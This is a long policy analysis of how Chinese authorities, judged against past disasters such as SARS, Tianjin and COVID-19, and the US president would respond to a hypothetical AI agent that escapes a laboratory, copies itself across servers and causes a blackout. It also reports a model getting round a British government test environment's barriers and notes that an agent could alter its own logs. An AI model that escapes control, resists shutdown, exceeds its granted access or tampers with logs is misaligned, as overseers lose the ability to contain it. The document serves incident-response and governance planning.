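The platform would be the most useful of these to the MSS. It would presumably need regular information from developers, cloud companies or both to give early warning. In that account, Chen did not name the agency that would run it. If the MSS did, its officers could learn of a laboratory accident before the CAC did. If the CAC ran it, the MSS would still probably receive its alerts. Stronger reviews would also give the ministry more chances to object to a product. Either way, the ministry would gain information and influence over approvals,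 which are the weaker degrees of control. Chen did not ask for authority to direct developers' work or take over their computers.

He also made these requests in the CAC's own magazine, which suggests he wants a bigger share of the existing system. But one article is limited evidence, and the 2026 article is partly an annual ritual. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen wrote for the same magazine in September 2025, when he described foreign attempts to suppress China's cyber industry as the greatest external risk to the country's cybersecurity.

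His other writing suggests the same thing, though. In an April 2026 article for the Party journal *Qiushi*, he listed the technology contest between great powers among six categories of threat to China, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). Caixin noted that the September article tied AI governance to the national security reforms in the current five-year plan. The plan runs to 2030, so the MSS has several years to get its platform, but an incident could bring it much sooner.

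### The People's Liberation Army

The PLA takes orders from the Central Military Commission, not from the premier or the CAC. The commission also makes its own rules for military data. If the escaped agent had belonged to a military project, civilian investigators might never see its logs.

In peacetime the PLA has little legal power over a private AI company, and commanders cannot occupy a developer's offices on their own authority. But if the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened, the legislature's Standing Committee can order national defence mobilisation, and a 2010 law then allows the state to requisition civilian equipment and facilities. An accident in a Beijing laboratory would hardly justify mobilisation, but a blackout that leaders blamed on the United States might.

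The army does have relevant specialists. In April 2024 Xi dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and communications units since 2015, and put three separate forces directly under the commission, giving him more direct control of each. The Information Support Force runs military networks, the Cyberspace Force handles attack and defence in computer networks, and the Aerospace Force covers space. An AI emergency would involve at least the first two, because the PLA would have to check its own networks for copies of the agent while searching for copies elsewhere. No single commander below the commission now covers both jobs.

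Military demand for AI gives the PLA a motive to keep civilian developers running. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, examined the PLA's use of generative AI in intelligence work through military media, academic papers, patents and procurement records, but cautioned that such sources do not necessarily represent official policy. A 2025 CSET study of PLA contract notices for AI found that state-owned defence groups and research institutes were leading suppliers, and that many younger private companies also won contracts. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, alleging that the company helped China's military to modernise, which Zhipu disputed. None of this shows that the PLA runs China's frontier laboratories, but as a customer it would object to a long shutdown. It would probably also want to study the escaped agent, since software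 that can break into a power grid is of obvious military interest.

Purges have weakened the army's leadership. By the end of January 2026, Xi had removed or placed under investigation five of the six officers who joined him on the Central Military Commission in October 2022, including both vice-chairmen. The sixth, Zhang Shengmin, was the military's anti-corruption chief. Commanders who have watched this will probably wait for explicit orders, so an independent military bid for control of frontier AI is very unlikely. They may also be slow to report bad news or act on their own judgement, which would make the army less useful in an incident such as an AI agent spreading across servers.

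### Control without ownership

Whoever took charge would already have ways to influence private companies, including Party committees, which give officials a contact inside the firm. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and the Company Law obliges companies to support one. In state-owned enterprises the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In private companies it usually has no such right, and much of its work is study sessions and recruitment. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a committee changed a business decision, so it is safer to treat it as a channel for messages than as a second board. Since 2020 the Party has pressed private firms to strengthen their Party organisations.

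Small state shareholdings have clearer effects. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot and the Chinese version of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a fund linked to the CAC took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Investors call these stakes golden shares because they carry far more influence than their size would suggest. They gave officials information about the companies and influence over content, and there has been no public sign that the state intends to sell them.

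Officials can also put pressure on AI companies' staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Other press reports at the time described travel restrictions on some DeepSeek employees. No published rule defines who is covered, so it is hard to know how strictly officials have applied the limits or whether they have eased them. They probably want to keep these people in China because few others know how to build the next model, whereas an existing model's weights can be copied. After an incident, the same pressure would keep witnesses and engineers in the country.

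Beijing has also used much harsher methods. Ant Group, the payments company Jack Ma founded, was about to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong in November 2020, in what would have been the largest flotation ever. In late October, Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Officials summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Regulators then made Ant reorganise its lending business under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) and said they had dealt with most of the problems.

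By then Ant's value had fallen from about $315 billion to under $80 billion, based on its own share buyback. But the state never took the company over. Ant kept running its payment app, and it now publishes its own large language models. In February 2025 Ma sat in the audience at a meeting Xi held to encourage private business. Officials had relaxed the campaign, but Ma never regained control of Ant.

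Didi, the ride-hailing company, is the closer precedent for AI, because the CAC led the case and the MSS took part. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and barred new users from registering, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app. Officials from seven agencies, including the MSS and the police, entered the company's offices later that month. Didi left the New York exchange in 2022, and the CAC fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The CAC let Didi register new users again in January 2023.

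During those eighteen months, people who already had the app could still book a car. Without a new law or a court order, the CAC punished the company severely and stopped its growth while keeping a service that millions relied on in operation.

The campaign against the wider technology sector wiped more than a trillion dollars off the value of Chinese technology companies, and leaders spent the following years trying to win entrepreneurs back. Chinese policy had swung before. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a study of China's AI policy, calls the period from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era". The Ant and Didi cases show that Beijing can move from indulgence to punishment in days and then take about two years to move back. Neither company had caused physical harm, however, so the cases are better evidence of the tools Beijing has than of how angry its leaders would be after a blackout.

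### The likeliest outcome

After a serious AI incident in China, the central Party leadership would most likely take control and keep private developers working under much tighter orders. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. **Xi and his closest colleagues would take the main decisions themselves.** An incident that crosses provinces goes up to the centre under the emergency law, and Xi chairs the relevant commissions. This premise is close to certain for a blackout. It is weaker for a near miss, which officials might never report that far up.
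2. **They would give the work to several agencies together, and the CAC would have a leading part.** In the Didi case the CAC led and the MSS joined in. The agencies' skills also complement one another, since the CAC knows the developers, the MSS can investigate people and trace foreign links, and the industry ministry understands the networks. The main doubt is whether the CAC would stay in front if many people had died. A vice-premier or a trusted troubleshooter such as Chen might then lead, with the CAC below him.
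3. **They would want Chinese frontier AI to keep advancing.** In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, as Xinhua reported, and said it must always remain under human control. Chen wrote in September that innovation should be the main driving force and security the baseline, in Cowhig's 2026 translation. The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law puts support for algorithms and computing power before risk monitoring, as another Cowhig translation shows. All these statements date from before any disaster, which is their weakness as evidence. Still, the reasons behind them would survive one. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and a long halt would throw that position away.
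4. **They could get obedience without taking the companies over.** Ant and Didi gave way within days. AI developers depend on the state for registration, electricity and much of their compute, and their founders live within reach of the police.

If all four hold, the Beijing developer would stop its tests on the first night and MSS officers would take its logs. The CAC would probably freeze new releases by every Chinese developer for some weeks. Work would then resume under conditions such as official approval before large training runs, registration of agents still in internal testing, and security staff in the laboratories who answer to the state. The founder might well lose his position, as Ma did. The central authorities would gain much more control over frontier AI, although shareholders would keep their shares.

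The argument depends most on the third premise. If China's leaders no longer wanted the AI industry to advance quickly, they would have less reason to keep its developers independent, and the other three premises would be equally consistent with a much harsher outcome.

### Nationalisation, a security takeover or a light response

Beijing sometimes takes over private companies. In 2018 the insurance regulator seized Anbang, a conglomerate whose chairman went to prison for fraud, and moved its sound assets into a new state-backed insurer. In 2021 the government barred school-tutoring companies from making a profit on core subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. A government willing to take these steps might also nationalise an AI laboratory if its agent had caused a blackout across Hebei.

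Anbang's policies and buildings kept their value under new managers, but a frontier developer depends on a few hundred researchers who could work badly, resign or, if they were already abroad, stay there. The state could keep the weights and the chips, but models become outdated within months. Full nationalisation would become more plausible if developers defied orders, if there were a second escape, or if war made the army's needs come first. A state-run laboratory alongside the private ones is more likely than either a takeover like Anbang's or full nationalisation, since it would give the party-state its own expertise without breaking up the companies that already have it.

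The MSS is more likely to be in charge in the first days after an incident than in the long run. Chen has already named American models as a threat to China's infrastructure, so investigators would probably suspect sabotage early, and the MSS can detain people and seize records during the investigation. If it found a foreign state behind the attack, it could gain a permanent role, with officers inside every laboratory. But Xi, who spent his first years in office dismantling the network of former security chief Zhou Yongkang, would have a reason to prevent any one security chief from controlling the country's most powerful technology. He would more likely keep the MSS as one of several agencies that watch the developers and, to some extent, each other.

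The most plausible alternative to Party-led control is a light response, in which officials could fine the developer, order an inspection of test networks and let other companies carry on. Some evidence from 2026 supports this possibility. When OpenClaw alarmed regulators, they restricted its use in state bodies but did not halt agent development. Reuters reported that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the barriers of a British government test environment. Moonshot still released a stronger successor that autumn, so any pressure from Beijing did not prevent the release. On 1 December, People's Daily described safe and controllable AI as a precondition of high-quality growth, which suggests growth was still the goal.

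Those incidents did no serious harm inside China, and Beijing could treat a test abroad as a foreign matter. An incident that left three million people in Hebei without heating would be harder to overlook, and a fine of one million yuan under the emergency law would look far too small. Whether Beijing responds lightly or imposes Party-led control therefore probably depends more on visible damage at home than on how dangerous the AI system was. If an agent copied itself to a thousand servers but was switched off before it reached the grid, its developers could remain almost as free as before.

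## What SARS, COVID-19 and industrial disasters predict

China's leaders have never dealt with an AI disaster, but they have dealt with five other disasters that are documented well enough to compare: SARS, the Wenzhou train crash, the Tianjin and Xiangshui explosions, and COVID-19. These cases only partly fit the pattern people often draw from them, in which local officials hide the problem, Beijing finds out and takes over, lower officials go to prison, and new rules follow. The ways they differ from that pattern matter most for AI.

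### SARS, 2002–03

The first known case of SARS, a coronavirus disease that often led to severe pneumonia, occurred in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, on 16 November 2002. Doctors in the province were seeing clusters of unusual pneumonia by December. In late January a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked top secret, but for three days nobody with authority to open it was available. A 1996 rule made an outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it.

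Guangdong officials admitted to 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February and said the outbreak was under control. On 3 April the national health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a Beijing army surgeon, wrote to two television stations that one military hospital alone had 60. Neither station used the letter, but *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April.

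On 20 April, 155 days after the first known case, the government raised Beijing's case count from 37 to 339 and dismissed Zhang and the city's mayor, Meng Xuenong. A vice-premier, Wu Yi, took over the health ministry and ran the national response. SARS killed 774 people worldwide, 349 of them in mainland China. Within weeks the State Council issued a regulation on public health emergencies, and a new disease-reporting system followed in 2004.

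Jiang was briefly a hero, but the authorities detained him in 2004, after he had also asked the leadership to reassess the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Meng returned as governor of Shanxi province in 2007, then lost that job a year later when a mine-waste dam collapsed and killed more than 250 people.

### The Wenzhou train crash, 2011

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, in eastern China, and a high-speed train ran into another on a viaduct, killing forty people. Officials acknowledged the crash without delay, since nobody could hide it and a vice-premier flew in to lead the rescue, but they tried to control the explanation.

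Workers broke up and buried some of the carriages within a day. The railways ministry's spokesman said this was to help the rescue, but journalists at his press conference plainly did not believe him. Rescuers had found a two-year-old girl alive after receiving orders to stop searching. On 29 July propaganda officials banned all coverage except positive news and official statements, and newspapers scrapped whole sections they had prepared. The weekly *Economic Observer* printed eight pages of coverage anyway. The local lawyers' association told its members not to take cases from victims' families.

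The official inquiry missed its deadline of 20 November, and the government offered little explanation, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011). Its report appeared on 28 December and blamed design flaws in the signalling, poor management and a poor emergency response. Xinhua's *54 punished over train crash in July* (2011) named Liu Zhijun, a former railways minister, among those chiefly responsible. Liu had lost his post in a corruption case months before the crash. His successor, Sheng Guangzu, had to present a self-criticism to the State Council but kept his job.

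The inquiry also criticised the railways ministry because it "did not issue information in time", as Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* reported. The ministry had both run the railways and regulated them. In March 2013 the government abolished it and divided its work among the transport ministry, a new regulator and a state company. The crash was one reason for the break-up, along with corruption and debt.

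### The Tianjin and Xiangshui explosions, 2015 and 2019

A fire broke out on 12 August 2015 at a warehouse for dangerous chemicals in the port of Tianjin, near Beijing. The first firefighters used water because they did not know what was in the containers. Two explosions at about 23:30 killed 165 people and left eight missing. More than 100 of the dead and missing were firefighters.

The central leadership responded within hours. The State Council's *天津港“8·12”瑞海公司危险品仓库特别重大火灾爆炸事故调查报告* (2016), the official inquiry into the Tianjin port explosions, records that a senior official led a team from Beijing to the site in the early hours of 13 August. Xi issued two sets of instructions and chaired a meeting of the Politburo's standing committee on the disaster. The CAC, which was in charge of controlling what people could read about it, barred journalists from posting on social media, closed 18 websites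 and suspended 32 more. Officials also punished over 360 social media accounts.

The concealment happened before the fire, as Ruihai, the private company that owned the warehouse, had stored dangerous goods illegally for much of the time since late 2012. According to Xinhua's *Report on the Special Major Fire and Explosion Accident*, port, customs, planning and safety offices had failed to enforce the rules. The nearest homes were about 520 metres away, though the rules required a kilometre. Xinhua's *Tianjin blast probe suggests action against 123 people* (2016) reported that the inquiry held 123 people responsible, including five at ministerial level. Chemistry World reported that a court gave Ruihai's head, Yu Xuewei, a suspended death sentence and punished 48 others. The head of the national work-safety agency, a former vice-mayor of Tianjin, was under investigation within a week of the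 fire. The government merged his agency into a new Ministry of Emergency Management in 2018.

The inquiry also recommended a single national platform to monitor hazardous chemicals. The State Council had already ordered nationwide inspections. On 21 March 2019, less than four years after Tianjin, a plant in Xiangshui county, Jiangsu province, exploded and killed 78 people. Chemical waste that the company had long stored illegally caught fire by itself and caused the explosion, according to Xinhua's *Cause of deadly chemical plant blast in East China revealed* (2019). Regulators had penalised the company six times for breaking pollution and waste rules.

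Beijing acknowledged the Xiangshui explosion at once and sent investigators, but local officials kept foreign reporters away from the site and the hospitals, and reportedly jammed journalists' drones. Sixth Tone's *53 Jailed for Last Year's Deadly Factory Explosion in Jiangsu* reports that courts jailed 53 people, 15 of them public servants. Two vice-governors received only warnings. The city closed the industrial park two weeks after the blast, and the State Council announced another nationwide inspection in November, according to China Daily's *Producers of chemicals to face inspection* (2019). A 2021 change to the criminal law allowed prosecutors to charge people for some serious safety violations that had created a real danger but not yet caused an accident.

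### COVID-19, from December 2019

Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases on 27 December 2019, and her hospital told the district's disease control centre. On 30 December the city health commission sent hospitals internal notices about the cases. The notices leaked online, and a national team arrived on 31 December. The public learned that day that the city had 27 patients, but officials said they had found no clear evidence of spread between people.

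Police summoned Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat, and made him sign a reprimand on 3 January. Her superiors rebuked Ai Fen, who ran a hospital emergency department and had shared a patient's laboratory result. The official case count then did not change for several days in mid-January, while the province held its annual political meetings. On 20 January, 24 days after Zhang's report, national officials confirmed that the disease was spreading from person to person. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

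Li died of the disease on 7 February. That month Beijing replaced the Party secretaries of Hubei province and Wuhan and sent in the central team that included Chen Yixin. Police withdrew Li's reprimand and apologised to his family in March, but a court later sentenced Zhang Zhan, a citizen journalist who had filmed in Wuhan, to four years in prison. China counted about 4,600 deaths on the mainland by mid-2020, and the pandemic has since killed millions worldwide. China passed a biosecurity law in 2020 and set up a new national disease control agency in 2021.

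### Where the cases break the pattern

| Case | What officials or companies hid | Delay before Beijing acknowledged it | Most senior serving official punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | The number of cases | 155 days from the first known case | Health minister, dismissed |
| Wenzhou | Evidence about the cause and the rescue | None | Railways minister, self-criticism |
| Tianjin | Illegal storage, before the fire | None | Head of the work-safety agency, for corruption |
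| Xiangshui | Illegal waste, before the blast | None | Two vice-governors, warnings |
| COVID-19 | Spread between people | 24 days from the first doctor's report | Party secretary of Hubei, dismissed |

National authorities concealed information too. In 2003 the misleading figures for Beijing came from the national health minister, and in 2011 a national ministry had carriages buried after the Wenzhou train crash. In January 2020 national health officials had a team in Wuhan for almost three weeks before they confirmed human transmission. The city's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but the law on infectious diseases gave him a fair argument.

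Delays were shorter when the harm was easier to see. Thousands of people saw the fireball over Tianjin, whereas a new pneumonia in winter looks much like the usual kinds. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but the difference between no delay and several weeks or months is large, and visibility is an obvious explanation.

Punishment usually stopped below the national leadership, but how high it reached varied. China's health minister lost his job over SARS, but national health officials kept theirs in 2020 after the COVID-19 outbreak.

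The five cases are also a skewed sample. All of them became famous, so they leave out disasters that officials kept quiet for longer. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), by Drexel and Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes one such disaster. In the 1990s, at least one million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many were promoted even after it came out. The central government did not promptly take over or punish them, and the same could happen after an AI incident that left no visible damage.

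### The reporting system built after SARS

The 2004 reporting system was meant to stop local officials from withholding bad news. Before SARS, officials passed disease reports from county to city to province to Beijing, and those at any level could hold them back. Hospitals now enter cases in a national network, where disease control staff at every level can see them at the same time. They have to report the most dangerous diseases within two hours and most others within a day. Drexel and Kelley put the government's spending on preventing another SARS at $850 million.

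The network works best for diseases on an official list. A doctor who diagnoses cholera can select its category and must report it by a deadline. China added COVID-19 to the list only on 20 January 2020, the day the government acknowledged that the virus was spreading between people.

Unfamiliar diseases fell under a separate procedure for pneumonia of unknown cause, which relied much more on judgement. The hospital's own experts had to rule out known causes before the hospital filed a report, and county experts then examined the case again. That gave cautious managers and local health officials several chances to intervene. According to press accounts, Wuhan officials told hospitals to get approval before entering cases, and in early January they set narrow criteria that included a link to one seafood market. Gao Fu, the head of the national disease control centre, reportedly learned of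 the cluster from the notices that had leaked online.

Even a perfect report would have gone only to officials. Officials in Beijing knew by 31 December that Wuhan had a problem. Most of the delay after that came from deciding what to tell the public, which the reporting network could not speed up.

The system did have successes. In 2013 a new strain of bird flu, H7N9, infected people around Shanghai, and China announced it on 31 March, within days of identifying the virus. Conditions were easier than in Wuhan, because laboratories had a recognisable influenza virus to look for, the outbreak was small, and leaders had no strong reason to wait.

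China's 2025 revision of its infectious disease law forbids interference with disease reports and protects people who raise a false alarm in good faith. This protection directly addresses what happened to Li Wenliang, but it has not yet been tested in a large outbreak.

### Whether rules for reporting AI incidents would work

China already requires fast reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Under CAC measures that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents above a certain grade within one hour, and most other companies must do so within four. Provincial offices must pass the most serious cases to the national CAC within another hour.

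These rules would probably work fairly well in the Hebei blackout. The power company would know at once that its grid had failed, would have a legal deadline for reporting it, and could not hide the power cut. But it would not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer in Beijing would have that information, though it might take hours to connect its missing agent to a blackout in the next province. Both reports would go to the CAC, so its officials could make the connection themselves if the developer reported at all.

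A near miss would be harder to classify. If engineers shut the agent down before it did any damage, the case would resemble that of the first pneumonia patients in Wuhan. The measures, like the grades in the generative AI guide, depend mainly on harm, and there might be no measurable harm. Someone at the company would have to decide whether the event counted and how to grade it. Even a ten-minute deadline from the CAC would make no difference, because it would start only after that decision.

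A better rule would copy the list, the part of the disease system that worked. Regulators could name events that a company must report regardless of the damage, such as an agent running outside its approved network, obtaining credentials nobody gave it, or continuing to run after an order to stop. Cloud companies could have the same duty, so that reporting did not depend on the developer alone. But the list would miss events that regulators had not anticipated, just as the disease list did.

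Chen's proposed monitoring platform might help if it collected data automatically. If it only received reports that companies chose to file, it would be a faster version of the procedure that failed in Wuhan. The 2025 measures offer lenient treatment to operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which gives companies some reason to report. An engineer who bypassed an employer to report an incident would need different protection, closer to that in the revised disease law.

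### Drexel and Kelley's argument that China is prone to AI disaster

Drexel and Kelley drew a much broader conclusion from China's disasters. They argued in *Foreign Affairs* that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China", for three connected reasons.

They start with what they call disaster amnesia: the Party censors news of accidents, so the public cannot demand reform and companies do not learn caution. They connect this to a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. They add that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader, and quote the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee on Beijing's tolerance of dangers that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". Finally, they argue that officials who fear for their careers hide early warnings, so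 a small accident grows, as in the Soviet nuclear disaster at Chernobyl in 1986.

In Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley argued that few people in China will think it worth speaking out, because whistleblowers there have almost no protection and rarely reach the public. The experiences of Jiang and Li support her on protection. The record is less clear on whether whistleblowers have influence, since the government changed its SARS figures and dismissed a minister twelve days after *Time* published Jiang's account.

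The fall in industrial deaths is the main evidence that China learns from disasters. By official figures, coal mines killed nearly 7,000 people in 2002 and fewer than 250 in 2020, while output more than doubled. Deaths in all workplace accidents fell from 29,519 in 2019 to 21,242 in 2023. Officials have reasons to understate these numbers. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths bunched suspiciously just below the annual ceilings that Beijing set for provinces. But slight undercounting could not produce a fall of more than 95 per cent in coal mining deaths.

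High-speed rail is a similar case. Drexel and Kelley listed the Wenzhou rail crash among scandals whose reforms had "limited impacts on public safety". China's high-speed network has since become by far the largest in the world, and its worst accident since Wenzhou was a derailment in 2022 that killed the driver. Wenzhou is therefore evidence more against their claim than for it. Xiangshui supports their claim, because the same kind of negligence killed 78 people there after a nationwide inspection.

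The state can also mobilise very quickly. Builders put up a 1,000-bed SARS hospital outside Beijing in about a week in 2003, and another of the same size in Wuhan in ten days in 2020. More than 40,000 medical workers went to Hubei from other provinces. Drexel and Kelley give this speed little attention, but it would matter after an AI escape, when officials might need to inspect hundreds of data centres in a day. But a fast response is dangerous when responders lack information. The firefighters at Tianjin arrived within minutes and sprayed water on chemicals that nobody had told them about.

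Attitudes in China's AI community have changed since the article appeared. The Carnegie Endowment described a significant shift in 2024 in how Chinese experts viewed and discussed AI safety. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report Drexel co-wrote, kept the main criticism of China but acknowledged early signs of concern for safety there. The article's argument has also become stronger in one respect, because Drexel and Kelley had to answer the objection that China lagged too far behind to build the riskiest systems, and that objection has lost most of its force now that the gap is a matter of months.

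The article's claim that China is more likely to have an AI accident is weakly supported. It relies on public opinion and on scandals in other industries, and includes little evidence about how Chinese laboratories test their models. The claim that China would handle an accident badly is better supported, but mainly for accidents that are hard to see. After visible accidents, China has responded quickly and often harshly, and has censored information about the causes.

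### How an AI incident would differ

China's past disasters are an imperfect guide to AI, and some of the differences would make concealment harder while others would make it easier.

Frontier AI comes from a few well-known companies in cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou. The CAC could have officials at their offices within the hour, whereas an illegal chemical store in a rural county can escape notice for years. But this access may not ensure early warning, since Wuhan was also a large city, with good hospitals and a famous virology institute. Having few companies also means having few witnesses. Doctors in several Wuhan hospitals noticed the new pneumonia independently, so one of them was likely to talk. Perhaps a dozen engineers would know about an escaped agent, all with the same employer and some possibly under travel restrictions.

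An AI agent could reach other countries within minutes. SARS took about three months to spread from Guangdong to a hotel in Hong Kong and on to the world, which gave the Chinese government that long to decide what to admit. A foreign company under attack by an agent would start its own investigation immediately, and Beijing could lose control of the story, as the Soviet government did when detectors at a Swedish nuclear plant picked up radiation from Chernobyl two days after the explosion. Foreign testers have already investigated Chinese AI, as the British government's did with Kimi K3. However, foreign discovery does not guarantee a quick admission. Thailand confirmed a COVID-19 case on 13 January 2020, a week before Beijing acknowledged human transmission. If the model's weights were open, Beijing could also plausibly say that somebody abroad had been running it.

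Computers keep logs, which record what a program did and when. Investigators of the Tianjin explosion spent five months reviewing 100,000 hours of surveillance video, interviewing more than 600 people and running simulations, partly because the blast had destroyed the company's offices. After an AI incident, investigators with good logs could establish what happened within days, and a cloud company's copies would survive if the developer deleted its own. But logs help only once somebody decides to look at them. They are also much easier to destroy than physical evidence such as a train, and an AI agent with enough access could alter them. If an anonymous user runs an open-weight model on private machines, the developer has no logs.

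The most important difference is that an AI incident may have no visible casualties. Photographs of the wrecked train carriages at Wenzhou spread online before propaganda officials could act, but there would be nothing to photograph at a data centre where an agent had copied itself. The explosions are therefore the better comparison for the Hebei blackout, and the two epidemics for a near miss. Even the epidemics produced hospital patients whose illness doctors had to explain, while a contained escape might produce no comparable evidence.

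### Lessons that carry over to AI

After a visible AI disaster, China's central leadership would probably take charge within hours. All three sudden disasters and the current emergency law support this. After an invisible one, the delay could be weeks, and the news might come from a leak or a foreign government. Having the laboratory in Beijing would make little difference, because national officials also concealed information in 2003, 2011 and 2020.

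China would probably halt the whole industry and lift the halt early. Three weeks after the Wenzhou train crash, the government suspended approvals of new high-speed lines and slowed the trains, then went back to building. Leaders treated the railway as a national achievement that had to be made safer, and they would probably see frontier AI the same way.

Private owners might not keep their companies after a serious incident, as Shanxi's coal industry shows. In 2009, the year after the dam collapse that ended Meng's second career, the province began forcing small private mines to close or sell, mostly to large state-owned groups, with safety as a main justification. The number of mines fell from about 2,600 to just over 1,000. This is the clearest Chinese example of a safety campaign that consolidated an industry by changing its ownership. Unlike coal, though, AI researchers might leave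 when the owner changes. A milder form of consolidation, in which Beijing allowed only three or four companies to train frontier models, would be easier to carry out and fits the precedent well.

The agencies that had approved the product would risk being abolished, and their officials would risk criminal investigation. Of the 49 people whom police and prosecutors first put under criminal investigation for the Tianjin explosions, 25 came from public bodies or a state port company. The railways ministry was abolished less than two years after the Wenzhou train crash, and the work-safety agency less than three years after Tianjin. This makes it less likely that the CAC would play a leading part in controlling AI after a catastrophe. If the model responsible had passed the CAC's own registration and security assessment, Xi might well give the work to a new body. If the agent had instead escaped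 during internal testing, which registration does not cover, the CAC could argue that it needed more power.

Investigators would also need to secure the evidence before anyone cleaned up. Officials under pressure to restore normal service might order a data centre to wipe every server, which would erase the agent and the best record of how it got out. The train carriages buried at Wenzhou could still be dug up, but erased data might not be recoverable.

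The last difficulty is announcing that the danger is over. In February 2011, eight years before the Xiangshui explosion, a false rumour of a chemical leak in the same county sent more than 10,000 people fleeing at night, and four died. Residents had lived through an explosion in 2007 and a gas leak in 2010, and had little reason to wait for official reassurance. After an AI escape, officials would have to say that no copy of the agent was still running, based on a search that few outsiders could check.

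## The legal powers an American president could use

If the agent had escaped from a company in San Francisco, the president would have no single emergency law like China's, under which officials could requisition a data centre and halt the developer's work on the same night. American emergency powers are spread across many statutes, most of which Congress wrote to deal with other matters, such as steel shortages, foreign sanctions and wartime radio. Six kinds of power could apply to an AI developer. They would let a president do a great deal to the company in the first week, but none clearly allows the government to take it over.

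### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the ventilator order of 2020, a company that receives a priority order from the government must accept it and fill it before its other contracts. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include restoring critical infrastructure. After the blackout, the White House could order a cloud company to free thousands of chips for the search. Customers who lost access could not sue the company for damages, and an executive who wilfully refused the order would risk a year in prison.

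The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to stopping work. A president who wanted to cancel a training run would have to stretch the act's allocation power, for instance by assigning the developer's compute to another use. The act also gives no power to seize a company. The 1950 version allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. Most of the rest expires unless Congress renews it every few years.

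It is less clear whether the act could force a developer to supply a different model from the one it sells. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order for something it does not make, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A developer would argue that a model without its safeguards is a new product and that its usage policy is part of its regular terms. The government would reply that it wants the same model with fewer conditions. No court has decided between these arguments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with such an order in February 2026 but used other powers instead.

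The nearest precedent for keeping a service running is from January 2001, when President Clinton and then President Bush ordered gas suppliers to keep selling to a California utility that was running out of money.

### Powers that need a foreign threat or a war

Two laws would give the president much more power if a foreign enemy were behind the blackout. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, applies once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. If foreign hackers had directed the agent, the president could freeze their assets and forbid American cloud companies to serve them.

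If an engineer in San Francisco had left a link open, the threat would be domestic and IEEPA would hardly apply. Government lawyers could point to copies on foreign servers or to foreign customers, which might justify restrictions on part of the developer's business. The act also excludes information and informational materials. TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, relied on that exception in 2020, when Trump tried to ban it under IEEPA and federal judges blocked the ban. A chatbot's answers look at least as much like information as TikTok's videos do. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, so the justices may be unwilling to find other new powers in its general wording. The last comparable use to succeed was in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the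 United States, under rules that rest on IEEPA.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further but applies only in graver circumstances. Once the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government may close wire communication facilities or take control of them, with compensation for the owners. For radio stations, a proclaimed national emergency or disaster is enough. Nobody knows whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility. The act's definition covers equipment and services incidental to transmission, which supports the government's case, but a cluster training a model transmits very little outside the data centre. Franklin Roosevelt used the section after Pearl Harbor, mainly on radio, and no president has used it against the internet.

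Like the MSS in China, the White House would have more legal power if it blamed a foreign state. It would have to decide whether to do so within hours, before investigators knew much.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 proved the quickest of the six powers in June 2026. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that an activity now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Under the department's "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Commerce had used such letters mainly against chip sales to China. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality,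 so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

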